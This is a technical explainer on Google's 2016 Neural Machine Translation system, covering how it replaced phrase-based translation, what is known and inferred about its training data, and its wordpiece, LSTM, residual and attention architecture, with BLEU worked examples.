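# Google's Neural Machine Translation system (GNMT, 2016): training data, architecture, and measured strengths and weaknesses

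## What GNMT replaced, and how neural translation works

Google's Neural Machine Translation system (GNMT) is a neural network that translates text one sentence at a time. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes its design and reports that it made 60 percent fewer translation errors on average than the phrase-based system then running Google Translate. The phrase-based system, which Google Translate had used for ten years, translated short stretches of words and joined them up.

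Google announced GNMT on 27 September 2016 and launched it that day for Chinese to English only, a direction with about 18 million translations a day (Le and Schuster, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, 2016). On 15 November, Google extended it to translation in both directions between English and eight other languages: French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish (Android Authority, *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages*, 2016). These languages accounted for more than 35 percent of all Google Translate queries, according to Google's launch post, *Found in translation*. The project began in September 2015 and was expected to take three years, but took thirteen and a half months (Schuster, *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, slides, 2017). By August 2017, GNMT covered 97 languages.

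The live system differed slightly from the published one. A week after the November launch, Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) disclosed in *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* that multilingual models served 10 of the 16 new language pairs. Each of these models is a single network of GNMT's design that handles several languages, and an extra token at the start of the input specifies the output language. They did not name the ten pairs, so Google Translate users that winter could not know which kind of model had translated their text.

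### Phrase-based translation

The older method starts from a large table of short word sequences and their translations. Its standard form goes back to *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003). One of the paper's examples is the German *es gibt*, which literally means "it gives" but is used to mean "there is". A word-by-word system gets this wrong. A phrase-based system stores *es gibt* and "there is" as a pair, so it can split *es gibt ein Problem* into *es gibt* and *ein Problem*, look up both pieces and write "there is a problem".

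The system has many ways to cut up a sentence, many translations for each piece and many orders to put them in. It picks the English sentence $e$ for a foreign sentence $f$ that maximises

$$p(f \mid e)\; p_{LM}(e)\; \omega^{\text{length}(e)}$$

Here $p_{LM}$ is a language model, a score for how plausible the English is on its own, and $\omega$ is a constant that adjusts the length of the output. The first term is itself a product over the pieces:

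$$p(f \mid e) = \prod_i \phi(f_i \mid e_i)\; d(a_i - b_{i-1})$$

The phrase score $\phi$ is the fraction of the English phrase $e_i$'s occurrences in the training text that had $f_i$ as their counterpart. The reordering score $d$ depends on how far the system jumps in the foreign sentence between one piece and the next, where $a_i$ is the start of the current piece and $b_{i-1}$ is the end of the previous one.

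Koehn and colleagues found that phrases of at most three words gave top performance in German-to-English translation, and that longer ones added little. So such a system stores most of its translation knowledge in very short phrases. Quality dropped when the researchers kept only the phrases that a parser recognised as grammatical units.

Multiplying the pieces' scores treats each piece as independent of the others, a drawback that Durrani, Hoang and colleagues (2013) call fundamental in *Can Markov Models Over Minimal Translation Units Help Phrase-Based SMT?* Only the language model connects the pieces, and it considers only a few words at a time. In Durrani and colleagues' baseline system, which was strong for its time, the language model scored each word from the four words before it.

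Agreement is the first problem. In French, "The keys he left in the drawer are rusty" is *Les clés qu'il a laissées dans le tiroir sont rouillées*, where the last word has to match *clés*, which is feminine and plural. A phrase table lists *rouillé*, *rouillée*, *rouillés* and *rouillées* for "rusty", and the English word doesn't determine which is right. The language model has to choose using the four preceding words, *dans le tiroir sont*. The verb *sont* shows that the adjective should be plural, but the only noun among those words is *tiroir*, which is masculine.

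Word order goes wrong for a similar reason. The German *Er hat das Buch, das ich ihm gestern geliehen habe, gelesen* means "He has read the book that I lent him yesterday". English puts "read" straight after "has", but the German participle *gelesen* comes at the end, with eight words in between. Durrani and colleagues' baseline had a reordering limit of six words, a common setting that keeps the search manageable. Under that limit, the system cannot move "read" into place, whatever its scores.

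### The encoder-decoder

Neural machine translation drops the phrase table, the reordering score and the separate language model. A single network learns the whole task from sentences paired with their translations. The network has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In GNMT, the encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each input symbol. The decoder then writes the translation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

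At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If $X$ is the source sentence, $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_M$ the encoder's vectors and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the tokens of the translation $Y$, then

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_0, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1};\ \mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_M)$$

where $y_0$ is a fixed start marker. Suppose the source is "The cat sleeps" and the network gives *Le* a probability of 0.6 as the first token, *chat* 0.9 after *Le*, *dort* 0.8 after *Le chat*, and the end marker 0.95 after that. The probability of the whole translation is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.41. (The numbers are invented.) Training adjusts the network so that the human translations in its data get as high a probability as possible.

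This is also a product, but unlike the phrase-based one, it follows from the chain rule of probability and assumes no independence between the parts. The probability of *rouillées* depends on every French word already written, including *clés*, and on the vectors for the whole English sentence. A trained network has all this information available but may not use it well.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) layers for both the encoder and the decoder, as does GNMT. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which takes in one token at a time and updates an internal state with each one. It also carries a memory, with learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. The gates make it easier for the network to learn links between words that are far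 apart.

In Sutskever's system, the decoder received only the encoder's final state, 8,000 numbers regardless of sentence length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this kind of bottleneck was why simple encoder-decoders did badly on long sentences. Their remedy was attention. The encoder keeps one vector for each source word, and the decoder computes a new weighted average of those vectors for each word it writes, giving the most weight to the most relevant source words. They could read these weights directly. When their network translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, the weight for *zone* fell on "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic", and the weights for the next two words moved back one source word at a time.

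Later comparisons found the expected gain in grammar, though none of them tested GNMT. *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) compared a neural system with the best statistical ones on English-to-German TED talks. The neural system made 70 percent fewer verb-order errors than the next-best system, according to the summary in *Assessing the Tolerance of Neural Machine Translation Systems Against Speech Recognition Errors* (2019), and it also handled agreement of case, gender and number better.

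*Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), a study of English-to-Croatian translation, gives better evidence about the cause. Annotators marked errors in the output of a phrase-based system, a "factored" one (phrase-based, with grammatical information added to the words) and a neural one. Agreement errors inside a phrase affected 88, 54 and 12 tokens respectively, out of 1,800 to 1,900 for each system. For agreement across the sentence, the added grammar made no significant difference (p = 0.88), while the neural system did significantly better. This result would be expected if phrase-based systems are weak because phrases cover too few words, not because the systems lack grammatical knowledge.

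### BLEU, the usual yardstick

Most published scores for these systems use BLEU, which a group at IBM devised. BLEU measures how close a machine's output is to "a professional human translation", as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) put it in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. It calculates the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human reference translation. It clips the counts, so repeating a word more times than it appears in the reference earns no extra credit. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares multiplied by a brevity penalty, which is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1 - r/c}$ otherwise, for a reference of $r$ words and an output of $c$ words.

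Take a shorter version of the sentence about the keys, with the reference *les clés dans le tiroir sont rouillées*, and three possible outputs:

| Output | Matching sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *les clés dans le tiroir sont rouillés* (wrong gender) | 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 | 1 | 80.9 |
| *les clés dans le tiroir sont oxydées* (correct, another word for "rusty") | 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 | 1 | 80.9 |
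| *les clés dans le tiroir* (unfinished) | 5/5, 4/4, 3/3, 2/2 | 0.67 | 67.0 |

BLEU penalizes a grammatical mistake and a good synonym equally, and it does not account for the severity of errors. In Schuster's example, "president" and "the" count the same, though a reader would miss "president" far more. Papineni (2002) acknowledged in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that, in the extreme case, a fluent translation that shares no words with the reference scores 0.

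In practice BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, so much of this noise averages out. On a Chinese-to-English test, the IBM group found that BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings of bilingual judges and 0.99 with those of judges who knew only English. But the judges were comparing three machine systems and two human translators, and a poor system is easy to tell from a professional translator. These correlations therefore don't show that BLEU can correctly rank two good systems whose scores are a point apart.

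Even the same translations can get different scores, depending on how the score is calculated. Sutskever and colleagues rescored the output of the best system at the 2014 WMT workshop, the source of the standard English-to-French test, and got 37.0, while the official site gave 35.8. Wu and colleagues used the same scoring script as the earlier neural papers, so their scores are at least comparable with the scores in those papers.

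### What held earlier neural systems back

By that measure, neural translation was already competitive on public test data in 2014. Five of Sutskever's networks combined scored 34.8 on the WMT'14 English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline. But neural systems tended to do worse than the best phrase-based ones, especially with very large training sets. Wu and colleagues attributed this to neural systems being slow, handling rare words poorly, and sometimes leaving source words untranslated.

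Sutskever's networks took about ten days to train on 12 million sentence pairs using an eight-GPU machine, and Google had far more data than that. Translating with a trained network was also too slow for a service whose users expect an immediate answer. According to Schuster's slides, an early version at Google took ten seconds per sentence. Two months of work on algorithms and hardware reduced this to 0.2 seconds.

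Rare words were a problem because early networks worked with a fixed list of whole words and replaced everything else with a single "unknown" placeholder. One test sentence for Sutskever's system concerned Ulrich Hackenberg, a board member at Audi. The French output had "Ulrich" followed by the placeholder. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, and their results allow a rough estimate of the damage:

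| System | BLEU, all test sentences | BLEU, sentences with no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau's network | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 | 35.63 |

On sentences without rare words, the phrase-based score rises by 2.3 points and the network's by 7.7. The phrase-based score may rise because such sentences are probably easier for any system. Most of the difference between the two gains is presumably due to the network's short word list. Such a list covers even less of a language that builds long compounds. In German WMT data, for example, 30,000 words cover only 69 percent of the nouns. Some researchers had the network copy unknown words from the source, which works for many names and numbers. Wu and colleagues judged this unreliable at scale, and it gives the wrong result when a name has to be written in another alphabet.

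Phrase-based systems were largely built to avoid leaving words untranslated. The decoder of Koehn and colleagues marks off each foreign word as it translates it, and accepts a sentence as finished only when no words are left. A neural decoder keeps no such record and stops when the end marker is the most likely next token, whether or not it has translated the whole source. Bahdanau and colleagues give an example from a network without attention. The English described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital", but the translation based the right on *son état de santé*, his state of health. The French is already garbled a few words earlier, but this phrase reads naturally, and a reader without the English could not tell from it that the doctor's job had been left out.

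GNMT partly addressed each of these problems. It used low-precision arithmetic on Google's own chips for speed, split words into fragments, and penalized translations that gave too little attention to some source words. On the day of the launch, Le and Schuster warned that GNMT still dropped words, mistranslated proper names and rare terms, and translated each sentence in isolation. In December 2017, Schuster still listed dropped words as an open problem, along with mistranslated numbers, such as "5 days ago" becoming "6 days ago" in Korean.

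## The training data: what Google disclosed and what it did not

Google used public sentence pairs (a sentence and its translation) to train the GNMT models that Wu and colleagues tested on the WMT'14 benchmark. It trained the models behind Google Translate on internal pairs, the production data, which it has not released.

The public data consists of 36 million English-French sentence pairs and 5 million English-German pairs. The German figure is rounded. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018), a later Google paper that starts from GNMT, lists the same sets at 36.3 million and 4.5 million. Wu and colleagues chose their settings on 6,003 sentences from the 2012 and 2013 WMT test sets and kept newstest2014 for the final scores.

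### One clause about the production data

On the size of the production data, Wu and colleagues wrote only that, for any one language pair, Google's corpora are "two to three decimal orders of magnitudes bigger" than the public WMT sets. Their conclusion repeats the point more loosely, as "several orders of magnitude". A decimal order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the clause implies a corpus 100 to 1,000 times the size of the public one:

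| Public set | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| English-French, 36 million pairs | 3.6 billion | 36 billion |
| English-German, 5 million pairs | 0.5 billion | 5 billion |

The four results of this multiplication are inferences. Google published none of them, and nothing in the paper narrows the range. Wu and colleagues did not report counts, sources, how they filtered the text, or sizes for individual languages. They also did not say whether the phrase-based system they compared with GNMT was trained on the same pairs.

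Google also didn't report how a model trained on production data scores on newstest2014. That score would have shown how much the extra data helped, because the architecture and test set would have been the same. The published benchmark scores come from models trained on public data, while the production scores come from internal test sets that nobody outside Google can use.

### Narrowing the range

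The best clue to the size of GNMT's own data is in Schuster's 2017 slides. A week of training covered about 300 million sentence pairs, which for English to French was "only 15% of available data". That implies a corpus of about 2 billion pairs, roughly 56 times the public French set and below the low end of the range above. The slides date from more than a year after the GNMT paper, and the corpus may have changed by then. The 15 percent might also refer to a longer run than the typical week, in which case the corpus was larger.

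Two later Google papers give counts, though both describe systems built on the Transformer, which replaces GNMT's recurrent layers with attention. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) describes one model trained on 25 billion sentence pairs that Google had mined from the web, covering 102 languages to and from English. The amount per language ranged from tens of thousands of pairs to almost 2 billion. The researchers had limited the data for the experiment, so Google may have held more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2021) reports using about 2.2 billion English-German pairs, some 490 times as many as the WMT'14 German set.

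So about 2 billion sentence pairs seems a reasonable guess for Google's largest language pairs in the years after GNMT's launch. If the 2016 corpora were of similar size, "two to three orders of magnitude" is right for the German set but too high for the French one. The 36 billion at the top of the French range is very unlikely, since it exceeds the total that Arivazhagan and colleagues used for all their languages.

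The count also depends on how strictly the pairs are filtered. ParaCrawl, a public collection of web text, held more than 4.2 billion English-French pairs in 2018, over 100 times as many as the WMT'14 set, according to *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018). But it was so noisy that the researchers using it had to look for ways to filter it. If Wu and colleagues counted raw pairs and Schuster counted cleaned ones, both could be right.

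### The smaller languages

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) repeated the claim that Google's production sets were "two to three orders of magnitude" larger than WMT's, this time for Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Portuguese, in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, which describes the multilingual version of GNMT. The only WMT data in that paper is French and German, so the comparison can't be pair by pair, and they again gave no counts.

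There is some reason to doubt the claim for Korean. Johnson and colleagues trained a single model to translate between English and six other languages in both directions, repeating examples from the smaller datasets until all 12 directions had equal weight. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), another Google paper, reran the experiment on the same data with a much bigger network. Most directions improved, but English to Korean fell to 16.62 BLEU, from 18.41 for the multilingual GNMT model. A GNMT model trained on that direction alone had scored 19.75. The researchers attributed the drop to severe overtraining, because the training data for the rarer pairs repeated a small number of real examples many times.

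Overtraining is hard to reconcile with a huge Korean corpus. The run processed about 3 billion sentence pairs, or 250 million for each of the 12 directions. If Google had 100 times as many Korean pairs as the public German set, it had about 500 million, so the model would rarely have seen any pair often enough to overtrain on it. Either something else went wrong with Korean, or the corpus was much smaller than the claim suggests.

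Multilingual training also changes how much each language's data counts. When one network handles 12 translation directions and trains only slightly longer, a direction may get as little as a twelfth of the examples it would get alone. Johnson and colleagues found that a shared model scored on average 5.6 percent lower on BLEU than single-pair models of the same size. A network two and a half times larger scored 2.5 percent lower. It is unknown which of its data Google used to train the multilingual models it launched in November 2016.

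### Where the text probably came from

Google had been mining translations from the web for years. *Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation* (Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that makes rough machine translations of a large collection of documents, then searches for near-duplicates to match pages with their translations. The team ran it on more than two billion web pages and a large collection of digitized public-domain books. Arivazhagan and colleagues, six of whom also co-wrote the GNMT paper, cite this method for their 2019 corpus. GNMT's data probably came at least partly from the same method, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Schuster named a source.

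Web text of this kind covers nearly every subject, which suits a general-purpose translation service, but it is also "extremely noisy", as Arivazhagan and colleagues put it. Some of GNMT's mistakes seem to come from such pages. In one of Schuster's examples, the input "xxx" was translated as the Chinese for "Oxford dictionary". In another, "The cat is a good computer" became a fragment meaning roughly "English translation of". Translations of news sentences often began with "Reuters". The model could easily have learned these errors from dictionary sites and news agency copy, though Schuster didn't trace them to particular data.

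Ghorbani and colleagues also note that web-crawled pairs can contain the output of other translation systems. By 2016 a lot of Google Translate's own output must have ended up on web pages, so GNMT may have learned partly from the system it was replacing. Nobody outside Google can check how much of this output the company filtered out.

### What Google changed when it had more data

Wu and colleagues changed little between the public and production models. The main difference was dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step to keep the network from memorising its examples. They used a dropout rate of 20 percent on the French WMT data and 30 percent on the much smaller German set, where they also trained smaller models for fewer steps. On the production data, they typically used no dropout and trained for more steps.

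The training schedule for the public French data ran for 2 million steps of 128 pairs each. That is 256 million examples, or about seven passes through the 36 million pairs. The production run in Schuster's slides covered only 15 percent of a single pass, so the network trained on almost every sentence at most once and had little opportunity to memorise any of them.

The vocabulary stayed at 32,000 wordpieces (words and word fragments) shared between the two languages, although Schuster put the number of distinct words at around 100 million. Johnson and colleagues also give the same network size, 255 million parameters, for single-pair models trained on WMT data and on production data.

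*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* reports a partial test of whether GNMT was too small for billions of sentence pairs. The researchers cut GNMT down to a few recurrent layers and added layers of "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few are active at a time, for a total of 8.7 billion parameters. On Google's production English-French data, this model scored 36.57 BLEU after one day of training, while GNMT scored 35.56 after six. On the smaller public French dataset, the larger model's lead was about the same after three days of training (40.35 to 39.22). GNMT's size seems to have limited it on both datasets, and the experiment gives no sign that the problem was worse with more data.

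### How much more data helps

Koehn and Knowles (2017) gave the best-known answer to how much data neural translation needs, in a paper on six challenges for the field. They trained a neural and a phrase-based system on increasing amounts of text and compared their BLEU scores. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one only with more than 100 million words of training data, or about 5 million sentences. The public German set is roughly that size, the French set is seven times that size, and a corpus of 2 billion pairs is about 400 times that size.

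Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the crossing point says more about the settings than about neural translation. Koehn and Knowles had used settings typical for large data sets at every size. Sennrich and Zhang repeated the comparison for German to English on transcripts of TED talks, with a recurrent network, as in GNMT. They ran it once with roughly the original settings and once with settings tuned for small data:

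| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Neural, roughly the 2017 settings | 0.00 | 25.70 |
| Neural, tuned for small data | 16.57 | 32.80 |

The untuned network reproduces the earlier finding and is useless when trained on 100,000 words. The tuned network beats the phrase-based system at both sizes. Much of the improvement on 100,000 words came from two changes opposite to Google's choices for its production data. Cutting the vocabulary from 14,000 symbols to about 2,000 added 4.9 points, and much heavier dropout, including the removal of whole words, added 3.4. The comparison somewhat favors the neural network, because the phrase-based system had no extra text for its language model, while Koehn and Knowles's did.

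Even after tuning, the neural system gained more from extra data than the phrase-based one. With 32 times more data, it improved by 16.2 points and the phrase-based system by 10.7. So a neural system doesn't need Google's data to beat a phrase-based one, but it does seem to gain more from each increase. Whether this continues up to billions of sentence pairs is unclear, because the largest training set had only 3.2 million words, or about 159,000 pairs.

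The closest evidence at Google's scale comes from Arivazhagan and colleagues, who trained a separate Transformer model for every language. For translation from English, the average BLEU score was 29.34 for the 25 languages with the most data, 17.50 for the middle 52 and 11.72 for the 25 with the least. Some of that drop may be unrelated to data, because BLEU scores aren't strictly comparable across languages and some languages are harder to translate into than others.

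Large language models have since changed the relationship. *Salute the Classic* (2024) returned to the six challenges with Llama 2, a general-purpose language model that had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary, mostly English text. The researchers fine-tuned it on between 10,000 and 20 million German-English pairs. The 7-billion-parameter version did best with 100,000 pairs (41.6 BLEU) and got worse with 5 or 10 million. The 13-billion-parameter version peaked earlier:

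| Sentence pairs | BLEU, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43.6 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 |
| 10 million | 40.0 |

They suggest that such a model has already learned most of its German, and seen some translations by accident, before fine-tuning starts, and that too many sentence pairs disturb what it has learned. GNMT, by contrast, learned both languages entirely from its sentence pairs.

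The large corpus still had an advantage on rare words. For words that occur only three or four times, a conventional encoder-decoder trained on 10 million pairs translated 42 percent correctly and left out 9 percent, while the 7-billion-parameter model translated 35 percent correctly and left out 13 percent.

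## The network: layers, attention and wordpieces

Wu and colleagues use the English sentence "Jet makers feud over seat width with big orders at stake" to show how GNMT splits text. GNMT cuts the sentence into 13 tokens, which then go through the encoder.

### Wordpieces

The 13 tokens are:

`_J et _makers _fe ud _over _seat _width _with _big _orders _at _stake`

Nine of the eleven words stay whole, while "Jet" and "feud" each split in two. The underscore marks the start of a word, so joining the pieces and turning each underscore into a space restores the original text. It also distinguishes `_over`, which is the word "over" or the beginning of a longer word, from `over`, which could only come later in a word, as in "lover".

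The wordpiece method comes from speech recognition. Schuster and Nakajima developed it in *Japanese and Korean Voice Search* (2012) because they needed word units for Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Their algorithm starts with single characters, about 22,000 for Japanese and 11,000 for Korean. It then repeatedly joins two existing units to add a new one, choosing the addition that most raises the probability a simple language model assigns to the training text. It stops when the inventory reaches a set size or the gains become too small. Refitting the language model for every possible pair would take too long, so they used "aggressive heuristics" to limit the candidates, according to *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (2020). With such shortcuts, building an inventory of 200,000 units takes a few hours on one machine, according to notes on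 *Japanese and Korean Voice Search*.

GNMT uses far fewer units, between 8,000 and 32,000 wordpieces. Wu and colleagues found that this range gave good BLEU scores and fast translation for every language pair they tried. They kept only about 500 basic characters for Western languages, and more for Asian ones, and mapped the rest to a single "unknown" character. So GNMT can spell out almost any word, but it loses very rare characters.

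The better-known relative of this method is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins the pair of units that occurs together most often. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of how language software splits text, gives the difference as frequency against likelihood. A small invented case shows why it matters. Take a text of 1,000 characters and the simplest possible language model, in which each unit's probability is its share of the text. The log-likelihood of the text is then

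$$L = \sum_k n_k \ln \frac{n_k}{N}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of times unit $k$ occurs and $N$ is the total number of units.

| Candidate | Separate counts | Times together | Units saved by joining | Change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* + *t* | 120 and 100 | 15 | 15 | −9.6 |
| *q* + *u* | 10 and 30 | 10 | 10 | +36.9 |

Byte-pair encoding would join *e* and *t*, because they appear together 15 times and *q* and *u* only 10. But *e* and *t* are so common that they would appear together about 12 times by chance, so joining them barely raises the likelihood of the text under the language model. The likelihood criterion joins *q* and *u* instead, because they would appear together less than once by chance.

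It isn't clear whether GNMT chose its wordpieces by likelihood or by pair frequency. Wu and colleagues write that their method maximizes the language-model likelihood of the training data, but in the same paragraph they define the goal as splitting the corpus into as few wordpieces as possible. Joining a pair that occurs 15 times saves 15 pieces, so the greedy way to reach that goal is to join the most frequent pair at each step, which is byte-pair encoding. For details they refer to the 2012 paper, which used likelihood. Johnson and colleagues call GNMT's algorithm very similar to byte-pair encoding, "with small differences", so the choice may have had little effect.

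Once the vocabulary is fixed, wordpiece software usually splits a new word by taking the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then repeating this with the rest. If GNMT's software worked this way, the vocabulary behind the example contained neither `_Jet` nor `_Je`, and the software split "feud" after `_fe` because `_feu` was also missing.

These breaks are not based on meaning. Neither *fe* nor *ud* is a meaningful part of "feud." The evidence that splitting words into stems and endings improves translation is mixed. *Between words and characters* lists four studies that found no reliable gain over byte-pair encoding from automatically discovered word parts, and one that found a gain. Hand-built grammatical analysis did help with Turkish, which was among the first languages GNMT served.

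The same history reports a more specific weakness in French, where vocabularies learned from data favor masculine forms because these are more frequent and because the feminine is often formed by adding to the masculine. *Rouillées* is therefore more likely than *rouillés* to be split into several pieces. GNMT probably shares this tendency, but nobody has published its production vocabulary.

GNMT learns a single set of wordpieces from the source and target languages together, so the same string splits the same way in both. This makes copying easier to learn. Earlier networks replaced the name Hackenberg with a placeholder, but GNMT can copy it from English to French piece by piece. Johnson and colleagues note that even Korean and Japanese share many pieces in practice, since numbers, dates, websites and some names use the same characters. When a name needs a different alphabet, the shared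 pieces don't help, and the network has to learn the transliteration. The two languages also have to share the 32,000 places in the vocabulary.

As an alternative to wordpieces, Wu and colleagues also built a mixed word/character model, which keeps a list of whole words and spells out any word not on it. If "Miki" isn't on the list, it becomes four tokens: an *M* with a prefix that marks the beginning of a word, an *i* and a *k* with a prefix for the middle, and an *i* with a prefix for the end. The prefixes distinguish these letters from ordinary one-letter words and make it easy to put the word back together.

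Under this scheme, a word is either one token or as many tokens as it has letters. "Feud" is one token if it is on the word list and four if it is not, while the wordpiece model splits it into two. A pure character model splits every word into characters, so the network would need 56 steps to process the example sentence, counting spaces, instead of 13 with wordpieces. In Google's benchmark tests, the character model took about five times as long per sentence as the best wordpiece model. The best wordpiece model also scored higher than the mixed model.

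### The encoder

Each wordpiece has its own learned vector, and the encoder receives the 13 vectors in order. They pass through a stack of eight LSTM layers with 1,024 nodes each, so a layer's output and its memory at any position are each a list of 1,024 numbers.

At position $t$, an LSTM layer takes three things: the input $x_t$ from below, its own previous output $m_{t-1}$, and its previous memory $c_{t-1}$. It computes

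$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_1 x_t + W_2 m_{t-1}) \\
i'_t &= \tanh(W_3 x_t + W_4 m_{t-1}) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_5 x_t + W_6 m_{t-1}) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_7 x_t + W_8 m_{t-1}) \\
c_t &= c_{t-1} \odot f_t + i'_t \odot i_t \\
m_t &= c_t \odot o_t
\end{aligned}$$

The eight matrices $W_1$ to $W_8$ hold what the layer has learned. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. (Wu and colleagues print $m_t$ in the first four lines. That must be a slip, because the output would then depend on itself, and their definition of a layer elsewhere uses $m_{t-1}$.)

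The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each memory number the layer keeps. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content, the candidate $i'_t$, enters the memory. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory the layer outputs at this position. All three gates depend on the current token and the layer's previous output, so the layer can keep a number through one part of the sentence and drop it in another.

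Suppose one memory number stands at 0.8 after "makers" and happens to track that the subject is plural. At the next token the forget gate is 0.9, the candidate is −0.5 and the input gate is 0.1. The new memory is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.67. If the output gate is 0.5, the layer passes on 0.335. Over ten tokens with nothing new coming in, a forget gate of 0.9 would shrink the original 0.8 to 0.28, while a gate of 0.99 would leave 0.72. An LSTM can therefore carry a fact across a long sentence, provided that training has taught the gate to stay near 1. (The numbers are invented, and nobody assigns meanings to the memory numbers in a real network.)

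An LSTM that runs from left to right encodes each word using only that word and the ones before it. After "Jet makers feud", the word "feud" could be a noun, as in "Jet makers feud deepens", but the next word, "over", makes the verb far more likely. GNMT's bottom encoder layer therefore consists of two LSTMs, one running from left to right and the other from right to left. GNMT concatenates their outputs into 2,048 numbers per token and feeds them to the second layer. The remaining seven layers run only from left to right, but they can still use the words to the right because every vector from the bottom layer contains information about them.

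**Residual connections.** Wu and colleagues report that each extra layer in Sutskever's system cut perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the network is about the next token, by nearly 10 percent. But in Google's experience with large translation tasks, simply stacking LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, "barely with 6 layers, and very poorly beyond 8 layers". Wu and colleagues report these limits from experience and give no scores for them.

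They suspect exploding and vanishing gradients are the cause. Training compares the network's output with the human translation and sends a correction signal back down through the layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is one half, only 0.4 percent of the signal is left after eight layers, and the bottom layers hardly learn. If the factor is well above 1, the signal grows far too large.

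In a plain stack, the output of layer $i$ is all that the next layer receives. With a residual connection, the next layer receives that output plus the layer's own input:

$$x_t^i = m_t^i + x_t^{i-1}$$

Here $x_t^{i-1}$ is the input to layer $i$ at position $t$, and $m_t^i$ is the LSTM's output. The layer now only has to learn what to change about its input. During backpropagation, the addition gives the gradient a path that doesn't shrink it, because the derivative of $x_t^{i-1}$ with respect to itself is 1.

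GNMT's residual connections start at the third layer from the bottom in both the encoder and the decoder. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. In the encoder, the likely reason is that the second layer takes in 2,048 numbers and outputs 1,024, so its input and output can't simply be added. During training, Google kept the memory and the residual sums within a gradually narrowing range so that the finished network could run on low-precision arithmetic.

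### Attention and the decoder

The top encoder layer produces 13 vectors, $\mathbf{x}_1$ to $\mathbf{x}_{13}$, which stay fixed while the decoder works. The decoder has eight LSTM layers, all running from left to right, since the words to the right don't exist yet. Before it writes token $i$, attention combines the encoder's vectors into one context vector $\mathbf{a}_i$:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_t &= \text{AttentionFunction}(\mathbf{y}_{i-1}, \mathbf{x}_t) \\
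p_t &= \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s_k)} \\
\mathbf{a}_i &= \sum_{t=1}^{M} p_t \, \mathbf{x}_t
\end{aligned}$$

The query $\mathbf{y}_{i-1}$ is the output of the decoder's bottom layer at the previous step. The attention function gives each source position $t$ a score $s_t$, the second line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the third line takes the weighted average.

Suppose the decoder is about to write *largeur*, the French for "width", and `_width` has a score of 3, `_seat` a score of 1 and the other eleven positions a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and eleven 1s, which sum to 33.8. Dividing each by the sum gives a weight of 0.59 for `_width`, 0.08 for `_seat` and 0.03 for each of the others. The context vector is then mostly the encoder's vector for "width", which also contains information about the rest of the sentence. At the next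 steps the weight can move back to `_seat`, since French puts the two nouns in the opposite order (*la largeur des sièges*).

The attention function is itself a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 nodes. Wu and colleagues don't write it out, but *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* does:

$$s_t = \sum_{d=1}^{1024} V_d \tanh\big( (\mathbf{x}_t U)_d + (\mathbf{y}_{i-1} W)_d \big)$$

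where $U$ and $W$ are learned matrices and $V$ is a learned vector. The researchers replaced the sum inside the $\tanh$ with a product of two separate $\tanh$ terms, which lets a computer score many source and target positions in one matrix multiplication. They found little difference in quality.

GNMT sends the context vector to every decoder layer above the bottom one. The top layer's output is then multiplied by a matrix with one row for each of the 32,000 wordpieces, which gives each wordpiece a score. The same exponential formula turns these scores into probabilities, which GNMT uses to choose the next token.

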